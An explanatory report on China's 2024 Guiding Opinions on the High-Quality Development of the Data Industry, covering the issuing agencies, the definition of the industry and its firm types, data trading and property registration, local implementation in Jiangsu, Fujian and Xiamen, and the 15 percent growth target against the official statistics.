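# China's 2024 Guiding Opinions on the High-Quality Development of the Data Industry

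## What are the Guiding Opinions, and what do they ask of whom?

The Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Industry are a Chinese government policy document on how officials should help the country's data industry grow through 2029. Six central bodies signed it on 28 December 2024 and released it on 30 December, as Fan reported in *China to boost high-quality development of data industry* (2024). The full Chinese text, the National Development and Reform Commission's *关于促进数据产业高质量发展的指导意见* (2024), is twelve pages long, with nine parts and an annex of technical priorities. Its document number is 发改数据〔2024〕1836号.

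The Guiding Opinions come from the parts of government responsible for planning, finance and training. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning body, is listed first among the issuers. The others are the National Data Administration (NDA), the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Finance, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which supervises the stock markets and investment funds. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not sign. Yet both had joined the NDA, the police ministry and the supervisor of state-owned firms earlier that week in issuing a guideline on company data, according to Xinhua's *China works to facilitate development, utilization of corporate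 data* (2024).

### The policy before it

Chinese policy treats data as a factor of production, an input to economic output like land, labour and capital. The Communist Party's Central Committee added data to the list in October 2019, in a decision that named it with six other factors whose contribution the market should evaluate and reward. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published the decision in Chinese and English as *中共十九届四中全会《决定》*. According to the US-China Business Council's *Five Takeaways from China's Fourth Plenum*, data had not appeared in this context before. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline on markets for land, labour, capital, technology and data, summarised in Xinhua's *China unveils guideline on improving market-based allocation of production factors* (2020). If data is a factor like land, it needs owners, prices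 and places to trade it, and much of the later policy is meant to provide them.

The nearest forerunner of the Guiding Opinions was the *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry* (2021), issued in November 2021 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which did not sign the Guiding Opinions. The plan aimed for what it called the big data industry to grow by about 25 percent a year on average, from just over 1 trillion yuan in 2020 to more than 3 trillion by 2025. It already contained many of the Guiding Opinions' themes, including data trading platforms, regional clusters and leading firms that work with smaller ones. It also listed obstacles, including weak data management inside companies and unsettled property rights.

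The *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), issued in December of that year, deals mainly with property rights in data. Its twenty measures cover property, trading, the distribution of income and security. Its best-known idea is to split ownership into separate rights to hold data resources, to process and use them, and to run the products made from them. For example, a hospital might hold a set of records, while a software firm has permission to process them and a third company sells the resulting index. The *Opinions* says China should "explore" such a system, so in 2022 this was a policy direction and not yet property law.

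Within a year, the government set up an agency to carry out the programme. The reorganisation plan that Premier Li Keqiang submitted to the legislature in March 2023, translated in DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), gave the NDA duties from two existing bodies. It took over the Cyberspace Administration's planning of "Digital China", smart cities and the sharing of information between departments, along with the NDRC's work on the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the basic institutions for data and the layout of digital infrastructure. The bodies already supervising data security broadly kept that role. The NDA is managed by the NDRC and ranks as a deputy-ministry-level agency, a step below a full ministry, according to Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023), which was based on the draft plan. The NDA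 opened on 25 October 2023. Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration, its significance explained* (2023) described the agency's field as largely unexplored, since no other country had listed data as a factor of production. China Daily reported that the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, had been chairman of the state telecoms company China Unicom.

Four other agencies signed the Guiding Opinions after the NDRC and the NDA. The simplest explanation is probably that the NDA, as a deputy-ministry-level agency, has little power of its own over schools, banks or the budget.

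By the end of 2024 the NDA was issuing policy quickly. The corporate data guideline came out within weeks of two other documents. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and three other bodies signed opinions on data labelling on 26 December and published them online on 13 January. The Commission's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) were signed on 31 December. Liu counted 21 data policy documents since 2024 in remarks that the Fujian Provincial Government (2025) published the following spring.

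### What kind of document this is

Guiding opinions are documents in which higher offices tell lower ones what direction their work should take. They are not legislation. Chinese agencies issue many documents below the level of law, and these do not have to go through the rulemaking procedures for binding regulations, as Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* explains. Since 2018 the State Council has required agencies to check that regulatory documents are lawful before adopting them, and a citizen in a dispute with an agency may ask a court to review the document behind the agency's action. Chinese legal scholars use the term "soft law" for norms that shape behaviour without the status of formal law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The “Soft Law” of the Supreme People's Court* (2020) traces the term to the late professor Luo Haocai. That article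 is about the courts' policy documents, but the term fits the Guiding Opinions well enough.

The Guiding Opinions are addressed to the development and reform commissions, data departments, education departments, finance bureaus and financial and securities regulators of the provinces, and to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with its own administration. No company is among the addressees. The body of the text uses the word for "support" (支持) about thirty times and the word for "encourage" (鼓励) about ten. It contains no sums of money, no penalties and no deadline except 2029. The passages on security refer to responsibilities that firms must meet and to the grading of data by sensitivity, but the detailed duties are in other rules.

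The Guiding Opinions set out no budget, eligibility criteria or application process, so they are not a funded programme. The closest they come is a line about using central budget investment for data projects that "meet the conditions", but they do not specify the conditions. The labelling opinions, which the National Development and Reform Commission and its co-signers issued the same week, are a little more concrete. They mention tax deductions for research spending and the vouchers that some localities issue for data and computing power, and they name the four central bodies that would coordinate the work. The Guiding Opinions contain no tax measure and leave coordination to the relevant departments "at all levels".

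Local governments add numerical targets and funding. The Fujian Development and Reform Commission's *福建省促进数据产业高质量发展行动计划（2025—2027 年）* (2025), a provincial action plan, cites document 1836 in its opening lines and then sets its own growth and project targets. The Xiamen Municipal Government's *厦门市促进数据产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025), also in Fujian, offers to repay up to 30 percent of the approved investment in selected data infrastructure projects, with a limit of 10 million yuan per project. The national text is therefore mostly useful to companies for predicting what their local governments will be willing to fund.

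### The goals for 2029

The Guiding Opinions set one numerical goal, which is for the data industry to grow at a compound average rate of more than 15 percent a year through 2029. Five years of growth at 15 percent would slightly more than double the industry's size. Unlike the 2021 big data plan, the Guiding Opinions give neither a starting year nor an amount in yuan, which leaves room for argument over what would count as success. Because the two documents define the industry differently, the lower growth target (15 percent, against 25 percent in the 2021 plan) is not in itself a sign of smaller ambition.

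The other goals are qualitative:

- a markedly better industrial structure
- a capacity for innovation in data technology that ranks among the world's most advanced
- a much larger supply of data products and services
- new products, services and types of business that apply data and AI
- a group of data enterprises able to compete internationally
- a marked rise in the industry's overall strength
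- regional clusters and a division of labour between regions, "basically" in place

None of these has an indicator. The issuers do not define an internationally competitive data enterprise or set a target number of them, and "basically formed" is a standard phrase in Chinese planning that almost any outcome can satisfy. Some vagueness may be fair in a field this young. Chen Ronghui, a deputy director of the NDA, told reporters in December 2024 that the industry was still at "the primary stage", according to China Daily's *Policy push to aid in data utilization* (2025). But the vagueness means that any later judgment of the policy will depend mostly on the growth rate.

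### The instruments, and who can use them

Most of the practical support in the Guiding Opinions is in the ninth and last part. The document does not assign each measure to a ministry, so the middle column below is based on what each body normally controls.

| Measure in the text | Body able to use it | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Central budget investment in data projects | NDRC | Projects must meet unspecified conditions |
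| Existing government investment funds, which should "invest early and invest small"; local sub-funds for the data industry | Ministry of Finance and local governments | Sub-funds only where a locality has the means |
| Financial products that suit data enterprises | National Financial Regulatory Administration | Lawful, with risks under control |
| Specialist investment firms for the data field | China Securities Regulatory Commission, as supervisor of funds | None |
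| University disciplines, vocational courses and continuing education | Ministry of Education | Training should follow demand |
| Technical standards and monitoring of the industry | NDA | Standards follow an existing national guide |
| Chief data officers | Companies themselves | Firms with suitable conditions |

The financial measures are meant to help young data enterprises, which often have little that a bank would accept as security because their main asset is a dataset with no agreed value. The Guiding Opinions therefore call for new financial products. They also call for better data appraisal services, so that companies can enter data resources in their accounts, and encourage experiments with data insurance and data trusts. The Ministry of Finance is responsible for accounting rules, and the financial regulator is responsible for insurance and trusts. "Invest early and invest small"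 means putting public money into firms at a stage when private investors may hold back. Local governments are also to keep lists of promising data enterprises and introduce them to investors.

The securities regulator has the smallest role, which seems limited to the investment firms that might back data enterprises. The text contains nothing on stock market listings or bonds, the two things a company would most want from the regulator.

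The Guiding Opinions give more detail on education, calling for new disciplines, people who combine technical and compliance skills, and recruitment abroad. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于加强数据要素学科专业建设和数字人才队伍建设的意见* (2025) followed with instructions on disciplines and digital talent. It backs degree subjects such as data science and engineering, and directs vocational colleges to look into courses on data cleaning, labelling and compliance. The state can largely carry out these education measures by itself, because it controls what most universities may teach. By contrast, none of the issuing bodies can appoint a chief data officer in a private company, and the Guiding Opinions only encourage firms to do so.

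The Guiding Opinions also ask local governments to build clusters of data enterprises. They argue that because data can flow regardless of geography, places without traditional advantages have a chance too, and they suggest attracting enterprises with easier access to data, cloud services, energy, land and skilled staff. In July 2025, the NDA announced that it would set up pilot clusters in the second half of that year (China Daily, 2025).

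### What large companies are to give up

The boldest requests are for companies, although the document is not addressed to them. The NDRC and its co-issuers want leading firms and internet platforms to move their data business into separate entities and make it easier for small firms to use their data, algorithms and computing power. They also want these companies to open data to others, as long as doing so follows the grading rules and respects the rights of everyone concerned. Platforms and government departments are also asked to open "scenarios", real operations in which outsiders can try out new data products. Public bodies are to share more of their data, and may license operators to develop it.

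Platforms have reason to hesitate to share their data, since it gives them much of their advantage over the firms that would receive it. The Guiding Opinions offer to protect companies' lawful interests in the data they hold, along with the prospect of income from licensing data to other firms on market terms. The value of this offer depends on property rules that mostly still have to be written. Two years after the central policy of 2022, the ninth part of the Guiding Opinions again tells officials to "speed up" establishing rules on data ownership, trading and the division of benefits.

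## Which activities and firms count as the data industry?

The Guiding Opinions contain China's first national definition of the data industry, as Wang, Xu, Wei and colleagues note in *数据产业的发展特点、模式和培育策略研究* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission and its co-signers define it as an emerging industry that uses modern information technology to develop data resources into products or services and promotes their circulation and use. They list six activities: collection and aggregation, computing and storage, circulation and trading, development and use, security governance, and data infrastructure construction. The list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so others may count too.

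The definition seems to require making a product or service for others to use. A steelworks that records furnace temperatures to run its furnaces better uses data, but it would not be part of the data industry until someone turns the readings into a product or service.

The Guiding Opinions also name six types of firm, and the annex sets out seven technical directions. Neither list corresponds one-to-one with the activities. The matches below are approximate, since the document does not provide any.

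| Activity in the definition | Nearest directions in the annex | Nearest firm types |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and aggregation | Collection | Resource, technology |
| Computing and storage | Storage; analysis, which includes cloud computing | Technology, infrastructure |
| Circulation and trading | Trading | Service, technology |
| Development and use | Governance, analysis, application | Resource, technology, application |
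| Security governance | Security | Security |
| Infrastructure | None | Infrastructure |

Technology firms span four of the six activities. The definition groups "governance" with security, but in the annex the term covers cleaning, quality checks, labelling and merging datasets. The passage on firms classes trusted data spaces, in which organisations use one another's data under enforced conditions, as infrastructure, while the annex classes them as security. The annex also lists large pre-trained AI models under analysis, so the industry extends well beyond selling data. According to GDN Online (2026), the official total for the industry is broken down differently, by product, and includes AI application software and "token services".

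### The six types of data enterprise

| Type | What it sells | Example | What the Guiding Opinions ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Data it lawfully holds | CNKI, a database of academic papers | Data that meets business needs; licensing between firms, with shared income |
| Technology | Tools to gather, store and process data | A maker of database software | More investment in innovation, above all original research |
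| Service | Help with buying and selling data | A law firm that checks whether a dataset is lawful to sell | Consulting, matchmaking, compliance and financial services |
| Application | Data products for a particular industry | A software firm that predicts machine faults for factories | Close knowledge of the industry and a good fit with its needs |
| Security | Protection for data, at rest and in transit | A maker of encryption software | "Intelligent" products that can protect large, fast flows of data |
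| Infrastructure | Cloud, computing power and shared facilities for exchanging data | Alibaba Cloud | Internationally competitive firms in computing, public cloud, low-code platforms and trusted data spaces |

Many of these firms started in other trades. Wang and colleagues find that resource firms often grew out of internet platforms and industry leaders, application firms out of software development, and service firms out of law and accounting practices. Most data enterprises are small. About two-thirds have registered capital below 10 million yuan, and the median is 5 million.

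Resource firms tend to be valuable because they hold data that nobody else has, but this can also harm competition. In December 2022, China's market regulator found that CNKI had abused its dominant position since 2014, according to *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

### From a sensor to a buyer

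A single batch of data can pass through all of these activities. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) lists datasets that buyers want. One entry is for recordings from a robotic gripper, to be used in training humanoid robots. The recordings should include laser distance measurements, colour images, force readings, timestamps, positions, and labels for the task, the scene and any errors.

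Suppose a logistics company supplies this dataset. It fits sensors to the grippers in its warehouse and records several weeks of packing, which counts as collection. A cloud provider, which probably counts as an infrastructure firm, stores the recordings. Technicians throw out the incomplete ones and line up the timestamps so each force reading matches the image from the same moment. Annotators mark where the gripper picks up a box and where it drops one. The annex classes both the cleaning and the labelling as governance.

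If workers appear in the images, someone also has to mask their faces, and the annex classes anonymisation as security. Another entry on the Beijing list requires masked faces and labels that are 99 percent accurate. Circulation begins when the logistics company looks for a buyer and agrees on terms. The robot maker that buys the recordings and trains a model on them is doing development and use, though it may not be a data enterprise, because it sells robots.

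CAICT describes two ways of building a dataset. The builder can start from a buyer's need and design the collection around it, or a company can look for uses for data it already has.

### How data circulates

Most data trading takes place outside exchanges, through direct purchases, subscriptions and software connections that let a buyer query the seller's database. This kind of trade is old. CAICT traces the credit bureau Experian back to 1803, when London tailors began telling one another which customers had not paid their debts. Data is hard to standardise because buyers want different formats, encryption and delivery methods, so the two sides usually have to negotiate directly.

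Data exchanges try to make this easier by listing products, setting rules and bringing buyers and sellers together. The Shanghai exchange lists only data products that comply with the rules and allows trades only for a specific use, according to Wang and colleagues. It also runs platforms for registration, trading and clearing. Exchanges are still looking for a service that firms cannot get elsewhere. By January 2025, twenty-six of them had opened specialised sections, mostly organised by use, and some also sell compliance services.

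The Guiding Opinions also call for firms that support trading on the data exchanges. Data brokers would help sellers find customers, and specialist firms would certify compliance, audit security, assess quality, value data and arbitrate disputes. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市数据商和数据流通交易第三方服务机构管理暂行办法* (2023) distinguishes "data merchants", who sell their own data products or market a client's, from third parties who provide legal, valuation or quality services. In the gripper example, a compliance adviser would check that the warehouse recordings were lawful, and a valuer would estimate what they are worth, perhaps so that the company could enter them in its accounts. Buyers have reason to require compliance checks because they may share liability for unlawfully obtained data.

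Central policy since 2022 has held that an exchange should not also act as a data merchant, since it would then compete with its own users. In February 2026 four central bodies named exchanges, platform companies and data merchants as the three kinds of circulation institution to develop, according to GMT8 Press' *For the first time in our country, we have clarified the cultivation* (2026). How soon to enforce the separation is disputed. Liu, Wei and Liu (2026), two of whom work for exchanges, favour strict separation once the market is mature but would let existing exchanges keep both roles until then, in *我国数据流通服务体系研究*. The legal scholars Hou and Shi (2026), in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构*, worry more about exchanges extending their authority to trades outside their own platforms, and propose giving them explicit duties as gatekeepers.

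Trusted data spaces are meant for data holders who do not want to hand over a copy. CAICT lists their main components as identity checks, identifiers for the data, digital contracts and controls on use. A hospital could, for example, let a drug company run an agreed analysis on its records while the software blocks any other use. Wenzhou has built a facility on similar principles, and Wang and colleagues quote its rule that data may enter but not leave. The Guiding Opinions encourage firms, research institutes and industry bodies to build such spaces together for whole cities and industries.

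Public data goes through a separate development process. The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council (2024), in *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见*, define it as data that government bodies, companies and public institutions produce while carrying out legal duties or providing public services. Under licensed operation, an authority registers the data, draws up a plan and signs an agreement with an operator, which develops products from it. National rules cap the operator's revenue and charges to prevent monopoly profits. In Fujian, the operator charges a technical fee based on the amount of data used, plus a fee for storage and computing, and waives the technical fee for public-interest uses.

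Chengdu has set up a company to do the first stage of processing and leaves later development to the market. Wang and colleagues credit this model with more than 250 data products but warn that licensing everything to one company can create a monopoly.

### Who has the right to sell?

All these arrangements are harder to make when nobody is sure what rights the seller has. The 2022 central policy proposed splitting ownership into three rights, but in October 2025 CAICT reported that there were still no workable rules for drawing the boundaries between them.

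In a case decided before the new guidelines, the courts accepted a "data intellectual property" certificate as initial evidence that its holder had obtained the data lawfully, but did not treat it as creating a new property right. *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026) describes the case. DataTang, a company that sells training data, registered a 1,505-hour speech collection, and another company copied about 200 hours of it. The first court applied trade secret law. The appeal court rejected this because DataTang had already released those 200 hours under a non-commercial licence, but it found unfair competition and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan.

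The government's main answer so far is the National Data Administration's *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), a set of trial guidelines on registering data property. The NDA released a draft in April 2026 and the final version on 4 July, according to MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026). The guidelines define three rights:

- The right to hold is the right to keep lawfully obtained data, directly or through someone else.
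- The right to use covers processing, combining and analysing data to improve one's own operations or to create derived data.
- The right to commercially exploit covers providing data to others, for example by transferring or licensing it, contributing it as capital or pledging it as security.

These rights are independent of one another, and several parties can hold the same right in the same data without excluding each other. This differs sharply from land ownership and suits data because many people can use it at once.

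In the gripper example, the logistics company could register all three rights in its recordings. A contractor that labelled them could normally register none, unless the law or its contract provided otherwise. If two companies merged their data without agreeing on rights, each could register the rights to hold and use the merged data, but would need the other's consent to register the right to exploit it. A firm that lawfully gathers public web data with automated tools can register the rights to hold and use that data. It can register the right to exploit a product made from the data only if the product does not substantially replace the source's own product. Government departments cannot register data from their official duties, but water, power and public transport companies can generally register theirs.

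Registration is voluntary. A registrar checks the description, the source and the claimed rights, then normally publishes the application for five working days so others can object. The certificate is generally valid for up to five years. Companies can use it as proof in sales, accounting, loans and disputes, and when they apply for recognition as data enterprises. Data service institutions are supposed to accept it without repeating the checks, which should make trading cheaper.

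The guidelines therefore provide usable rules for who may do what with a dataset, but weaker ones for what happens when someone ignores those rights. The draft proposed no new enforcement right, as China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) observed, and unresolved disputes still go to arbitration or the courts. The intellectual property authorities also run the separate system that DataTang used, which had issued more than 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025. Huang and colleagues find the relationship between the two systems still unclear.

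### Where Jiangsu draws the line

Local authorities have to decide which firms to support, so they need a more precise boundary than the Guiding Opinions offer. The Jiangsu Digitalisation Association's *数据企业认定评估指南* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to draw one. The association issued it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is an association standard, not a law, but several city data bureaus helped draft it.

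The standard uses the six national types and adds tests for each. Resource firms must have produced or gathered at least 10 terabytes if they work with public data, or 1 terabyte if they work with a particular industry's data. The threshold is 100 gigabytes for firms that clean and combine data. The figure for internet-data firms is 100 bytes, about the length of a short sentence, and is almost certainly a misprint. Volume is a crude test, because a few hundred hours of video can fill a terabyte while a valuable set of company accounts may take up very little space.

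Firms that pass are scored out of 100 on their core business, cooperation with others, technical innovation and market development. A score from 60 to just under 75 makes a firm a "seed enterprise", from 75 to just under 90 a "growth enterprise", and from 90 upwards a "leading enterprise". The weights vary by type of firm. Service firms can earn up to 15 points for the number of data-related associations and similar bodies they have joined, which gives them a reason to join groups like the association behind the standard.

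Jiangsu defines the industry broadly. Its infrastructure category includes makers of chips, servers and storage devices, none of which appear in the Guiding Opinions' paragraph on infrastructure firms, although the annex mentions high-performance memory. The service category includes legal risk advice, compliance assessments, and the valuation and auditing of data assets. A firm must do data-related business, but the standard sets no minimum share of revenue from it. The Anhui Data Resources Administration's *安徽省数据企业培育认定实施细则* (2025) uses the same six types but covers firms "mainly" engaged in processing data. On paper, a general chip maker could therefore qualify in Jiangsu but not in Anhui.

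The categories are unsettled, and sources classify labelling firms differently. The annex puts labelling under governance, which is not one of the six firm types. Jiangsu lists labelling under technology firms, along with cleaning and analysis. Wang and colleagues treat labelling companies as resource firms, while CAICT calls DataTang and its rival Speechocean data service providers. Part of the confusion arises because "labelling" has more than one meaning. In a narrow sense, it means adding human knowledge to raw data in a form that machines can recognise, but CAICT's *数据标注产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025) also gives a broad sense that includes screening, cleaning and quality checks.

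These firms are probably best sorted by what they sell. A company that records, labels and sells its own speech collections is a resource firm, while one that labels other companies' data under contract is closer to a technology or service firm. The classification could affect a contractor's score in Jiangsu. As a technology firm, it would need research, patents and graduate researchers to earn most of the 40 points for innovation. It would also struggle as a resource firm, because 20 points depend on how much of its own data it stores, and it normally has no right to register its clients' data. Jiangsu lets firms apply under several types, with priority for the one in which they are strongest.

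The nearest thing to a national list is the Data Industry Map, which the National Institute of Data Development and its partners released on 28 August 2025. It contains 2,220 firms, according to SESEC's *China releases Data Industry Map (2025)*:

| Type | Firms on the Map |
|---|---|
| Application | 531 |
| Technology | 474 |
| Resource | 436 |
| Service | 430 |
| Infrastructure | 195 |
| Security | 154 |

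The six counts add up exactly to the total, so the compilers seem to have given each firm a single type, even if it fit several. Ran and Li (2025) put the number of data enterprises in China at more than 400,000 in 2024. The Map covers only about one in 180 of these, so its proportions are a weak guide to the make-up of the whole industry.

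## Is the industry growing by 15 percent a year, and what does that figure measure?

By the official count, the data industry is growing just fast enough to meet the target of more than 15 percent a year. It grew 15.7 percent in 2025, from 5.86 trillion yuan to 6.78 trillion, according to *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (Yin and Liu, 2026). However, the official estimate of its size nearly tripled between May and August 2025, and officials do not seem to have published the method behind either estimate.

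### The arithmetic of the target

Compounded growth of 15 percent a year would turn 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024 into 6.74 trillion in 2025, 7.75 trillion in 2026 and about 11.8 trillion in 2029. Because the target is an average, a strong year can make up for a weak one. After the 2025 result, the industry needs to grow about 14.8 percent a year to reach 11.8 trillion by 2029.

The lack of a base year has made little difference so far because actual growth has stayed close to 15 percent. The 2029 threshold is 11.7 trillion yuan counting from 2023, 11.8 trillion from 2024 and 11.9 trillion from 2025.

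| Year | Industry scale (trillion yuan) | Growth | Data enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2.7 (calculated) | | |
| 2023 | 5.06 | about 23% a year since 2020 | |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 15.8% | over 400,000 |
| 2025 | 6.78 | 15.7% | 482,000 |
| 2029 | 11.8 (at 15% a year) | | |

The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Xinhua's *6.78万亿元 我国数据产业稳健增长* (高 and 向, 2026). The 2020 figure is derived from Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025), in which the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, said the industry had grown by 117 percent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. That is about 21 percent a year.

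The target is therefore well below the recent average. But growth had already slowed to 15.8 percent in 2024, the year the six bodies signed the Guiding Opinions, so the target amounts to keeping up that year's pace.

In January 2024, seventeen government departments set a higher target in a plan to spread the use of data across the economy, which CSET translated as *Three-Year Action Plan for “Data Factor of Production ×” (2024-2026)*. The plan aimed for the data industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year, according to Fan (2024), *Data guideline set to boost high-quality development*. On the current series, growth fell short of that rate in both 2024 and 2025, and the industry would have to grow by about 29 percent in 2026 to bring the three-year average up to 20 percent. The comparison is loose because the plan came before the national definition of the industry.

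### Why did the estimate change so much?

Official figures were much lower in May 2025, when the state broadcaster's website, in 央视网's *2030年我国数据产业规模将达7.5万亿元* (2025), reported more than 190,000 firms and an industry size of over 2 trillion yuan. It gave a forecast of 7.5 trillion yuan for 2030, based on annual growth of 20 percent or more. By August, officials were reporting more than 400,000 firms and 5.86 trillion yuan.

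The August forecast put the industry's size in 2030 at above 13 trillion yuan, according to *In 2030, it is estimated that the scale of China's data industry* (2025), a GMT8 Press brief that misnames the NDA as the National Bureau of Statistics. Growth of 15 percent a year from 5.86 trillion yuan gives 13.6 trillion in 2030, so the forecast is probably the target extended by a year and adds little independent evidence.

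An industry can't triple in size in three months, so the two estimates must cover different things or different years. The May figures seem to be older. At 20 percent a year, about 2.1 trillion yuan takes seven years to reach 7.5 trillion, which suggests that the starting figure was for 2023. But the later series puts 2023 at 5.06 trillion, well over twice the May figure. The number of firms also doubled, so the later estimate most likely covers many more kinds of company. The Guiding Opinions' broad definition, which includes cloud computing and database software, would widen the coverage in this way.

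The current series also implies that the industry's size in 2020 was 2.7 trillion yuan, much larger than the roughly 1 trillion yuan given in the 2021 big data plan.

The 央视网 report gives no source or method for its 2 trillion yuan figure. China Daily's *每日一词 | 数据产业 data industry* (2025) and Fan's *Data sector to see leapfrog development* (2025) attribute the August figures to the National Institute of Data Development, a research body under the NDA. The same institute produced the report with the 2025 total. Neither year's announcement explains which firms the institute counted, or whether it included all of their revenue or only the part from data. Publishing the method would be an obvious part of the monitoring that the Guiding Opinions call for.

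The lack of a method matters because the official total for 2025 was only about 41 billion yuan higher than 15 percent growth would have produced. Including or excluding a few large companies could decide whether the industry met the target. The choice of base value matters even more. If the industry had stood at 2 trillion yuan in 2024, the 2029 threshold would be about 4 trillion, less than the official figure for 2023.

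### What the 6.78 trillion yuan includes

Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, 4.99 trillion yuan, came from two groups of products. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78tr yuan amid AI boom* (2026) describes them as data-related software, including AI applications, and data resource products, including token services. Token services charge for the use of an AI model by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text or other data, that the model reads or produces.

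This makes the total a doubtful measure of how much data is being traded. A company that charges for a chatbot's answers adds to the total even if it never sells a dataset. Yin and Liu report that Zhang Ping'an, the chairman of Huawei Cloud, said token consumption in China had grown more than a thousandfold in two years. The official figures do not list token services separately, and officials have not said whether the 2024 total counted them in the same way. If it did not, some of the growth in 2025 came from a change in what was counted.

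Wang Wei, an official at the institute, said that products and services closely related to AI made up more than 70 percent of the industry's total output value, according to the state broadcaster's *中国数据产业规模超6万亿元* (央视新闻, 2026). Wang was probably referring to the same 4.99 trillion yuan. If so, "closely related to AI" covers all data-related software, much of which would exist without AI.

Wang's remark also indicates that the figure measures output value, which is the value of everything firms produce, including what other firms buy and build into their own products. Value added subtracts those purchases, and a transaction total counts only what buyers pay for a particular kind of product.

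Suppose the logistics company in the gripper example sells its recordings for 1 million yuan. A specialist labels them and sells the finished dataset for 1.5 million, and a software firm uses it to build a program that it sells for 3 million. If none of them buys anything else, their combined output is 5.5 million yuan, but their value added is 3 million. Data trading comes to 2.5 million, because the last sale is software rather than data.

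For this reason, the following official figures for 2024 are hard to compare:

| Figure | Kind of measure | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Data industry | Output value | 5.86 trillion |
| Core industries of the digital economy | Value added | 14.09 trillion |
| "Digital factor-driven" part of the core industries | Value added | 2.65 trillion |
| Data market | Transactions | over 160 billion |

The two value-added figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). The bureau defines value added, names its classification, which has 126 subcategories of industry, and lists the economic census among its sources, so readers can tell roughly what the figures cover. They cannot do this for the data industry. The core industries made up 10.5 percent of GDP. Dividing the data industry's 5.86 trillion by GDP gives 4.4 percent,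 but this would overstate its share, because GDP measures value added and the 5.86 trillion does not.

The trading figure is an NDA estimate, and Xinhua's *China's 2024 data market transaction volume tops 160 billion yuan* (2025) put its growth at more than 30 percent. Trading was equal to less than 3 percent of the industry's output, which suggests that selling data as such is a small part of what the official total measures. Firms also earn money from software, computing power and advice.

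Even the trading figure is uncertain. About 20 percent of data transactions in 2024 went through official exchanges or were registered with them, up from under 5 percent in 2021, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). The Commission, which advises the US Congress, warns that sources conflict on the exchanges' volumes and often don't separate annual from cumulative totals.

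Trading probably kept growing quickly in 2025. Officials said transactions of companies' data products and services rose 39.8 percent, according to another GMT8 Press brief, *In 2025, the transaction volume of data products and services* (2026). The number apparently comes from the NDA press conference covered in Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). If it covers the same trades as the 160 billion yuan figure, the market reached about 224 billion yuan in 2025.

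### Fujian's targets and Xiamen's subsidies

The Fujian Development and Reform Commission set a target of compound growth above 20 percent a year through 2027. This is higher than the 15 percent in the Guiding Opinions and the same as the rate in the national plan of January 2024. Fujian's plan gives no base value either. It calls for at least five data industry clusters, ten smaller data parks and 300 leading or innovative data enterprises. The province offers up to 10 million yuan to each cluster it selects, and up to 20 million to one that wins national status. This offer expires at the end of 2026, a year before the plan does.

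The Xiamen Municipal Government offers companies a long list of payments, in addition to the infrastructure grants. Its measures run to the end of 2027 and cover qualifying work from January 2025. They include:

| What the city supports | Payment | Limit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Building a dataset that the city selects for its quality | Up to 30% of approved investment | 5 million |
| Selling at least 1 million yuan of data a year through an exchange | Up to 5% of sales | 2 million a year |
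| Providing at least 1 million yuan a year of compliance, valuation or similar services | Up to 10% of the contract value | 2 million |
| Borrowing against data assets, for firms on the city's list | Interest above 1.5% | 2 million a year |
| Registering a data product and listing it on an exchange for the first time | One-off reward | 100,000 |
| Winning national status for a data industry cluster | One-off support | 30 million |

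The sales reward applies only to trades through an exchange, so a company that already sells data directly to a customer can earn up to 5 percent more by moving the deal onto one. Rising exchange volumes in Xiamen could therefore come partly from existing sales that moved onto an exchange, which is another reason for caution about trading figures.

Xiamen also supports securities backed by data assets, but national regulators stopped approving new issues in June 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission attributes the halt to questionable underwriting and heavy use by local government financing vehicles, the companies through which local governments borrow. Some of these companies were using the securities to get around Beijing's limits on local debt.

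### Where are the pilot clusters?

Much less is known about the national pilot clusters. Yu Ying, a deputy head of the NDA, said in July 2025 that they would build on each region's resources and existing industries (Fan, 2025, *China to intensify efforts to develop data industry*). A month later, Liu said that the NDA was deploying the first group (GMT8 Press, 2025, *Director Liu Liehong of the National Bureau of Statistics*). The NDA does not seem to have published a list of the chosen places or of what they received. In Fujian's plan, dated 24 September 2025, national status is still something to compete for, and the funding offered there and in Xiamen is local.

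The clusters are easy to confuse with the seven digital economy pilot zones that the NDA named in October 2025. Xinhua's *China set to establish 7 national digital economy pilot zones* (2025) lists the zones as Tianjin, Xiong'an, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Sichuan. The zones belong to a separate programme of 158 reform measures.

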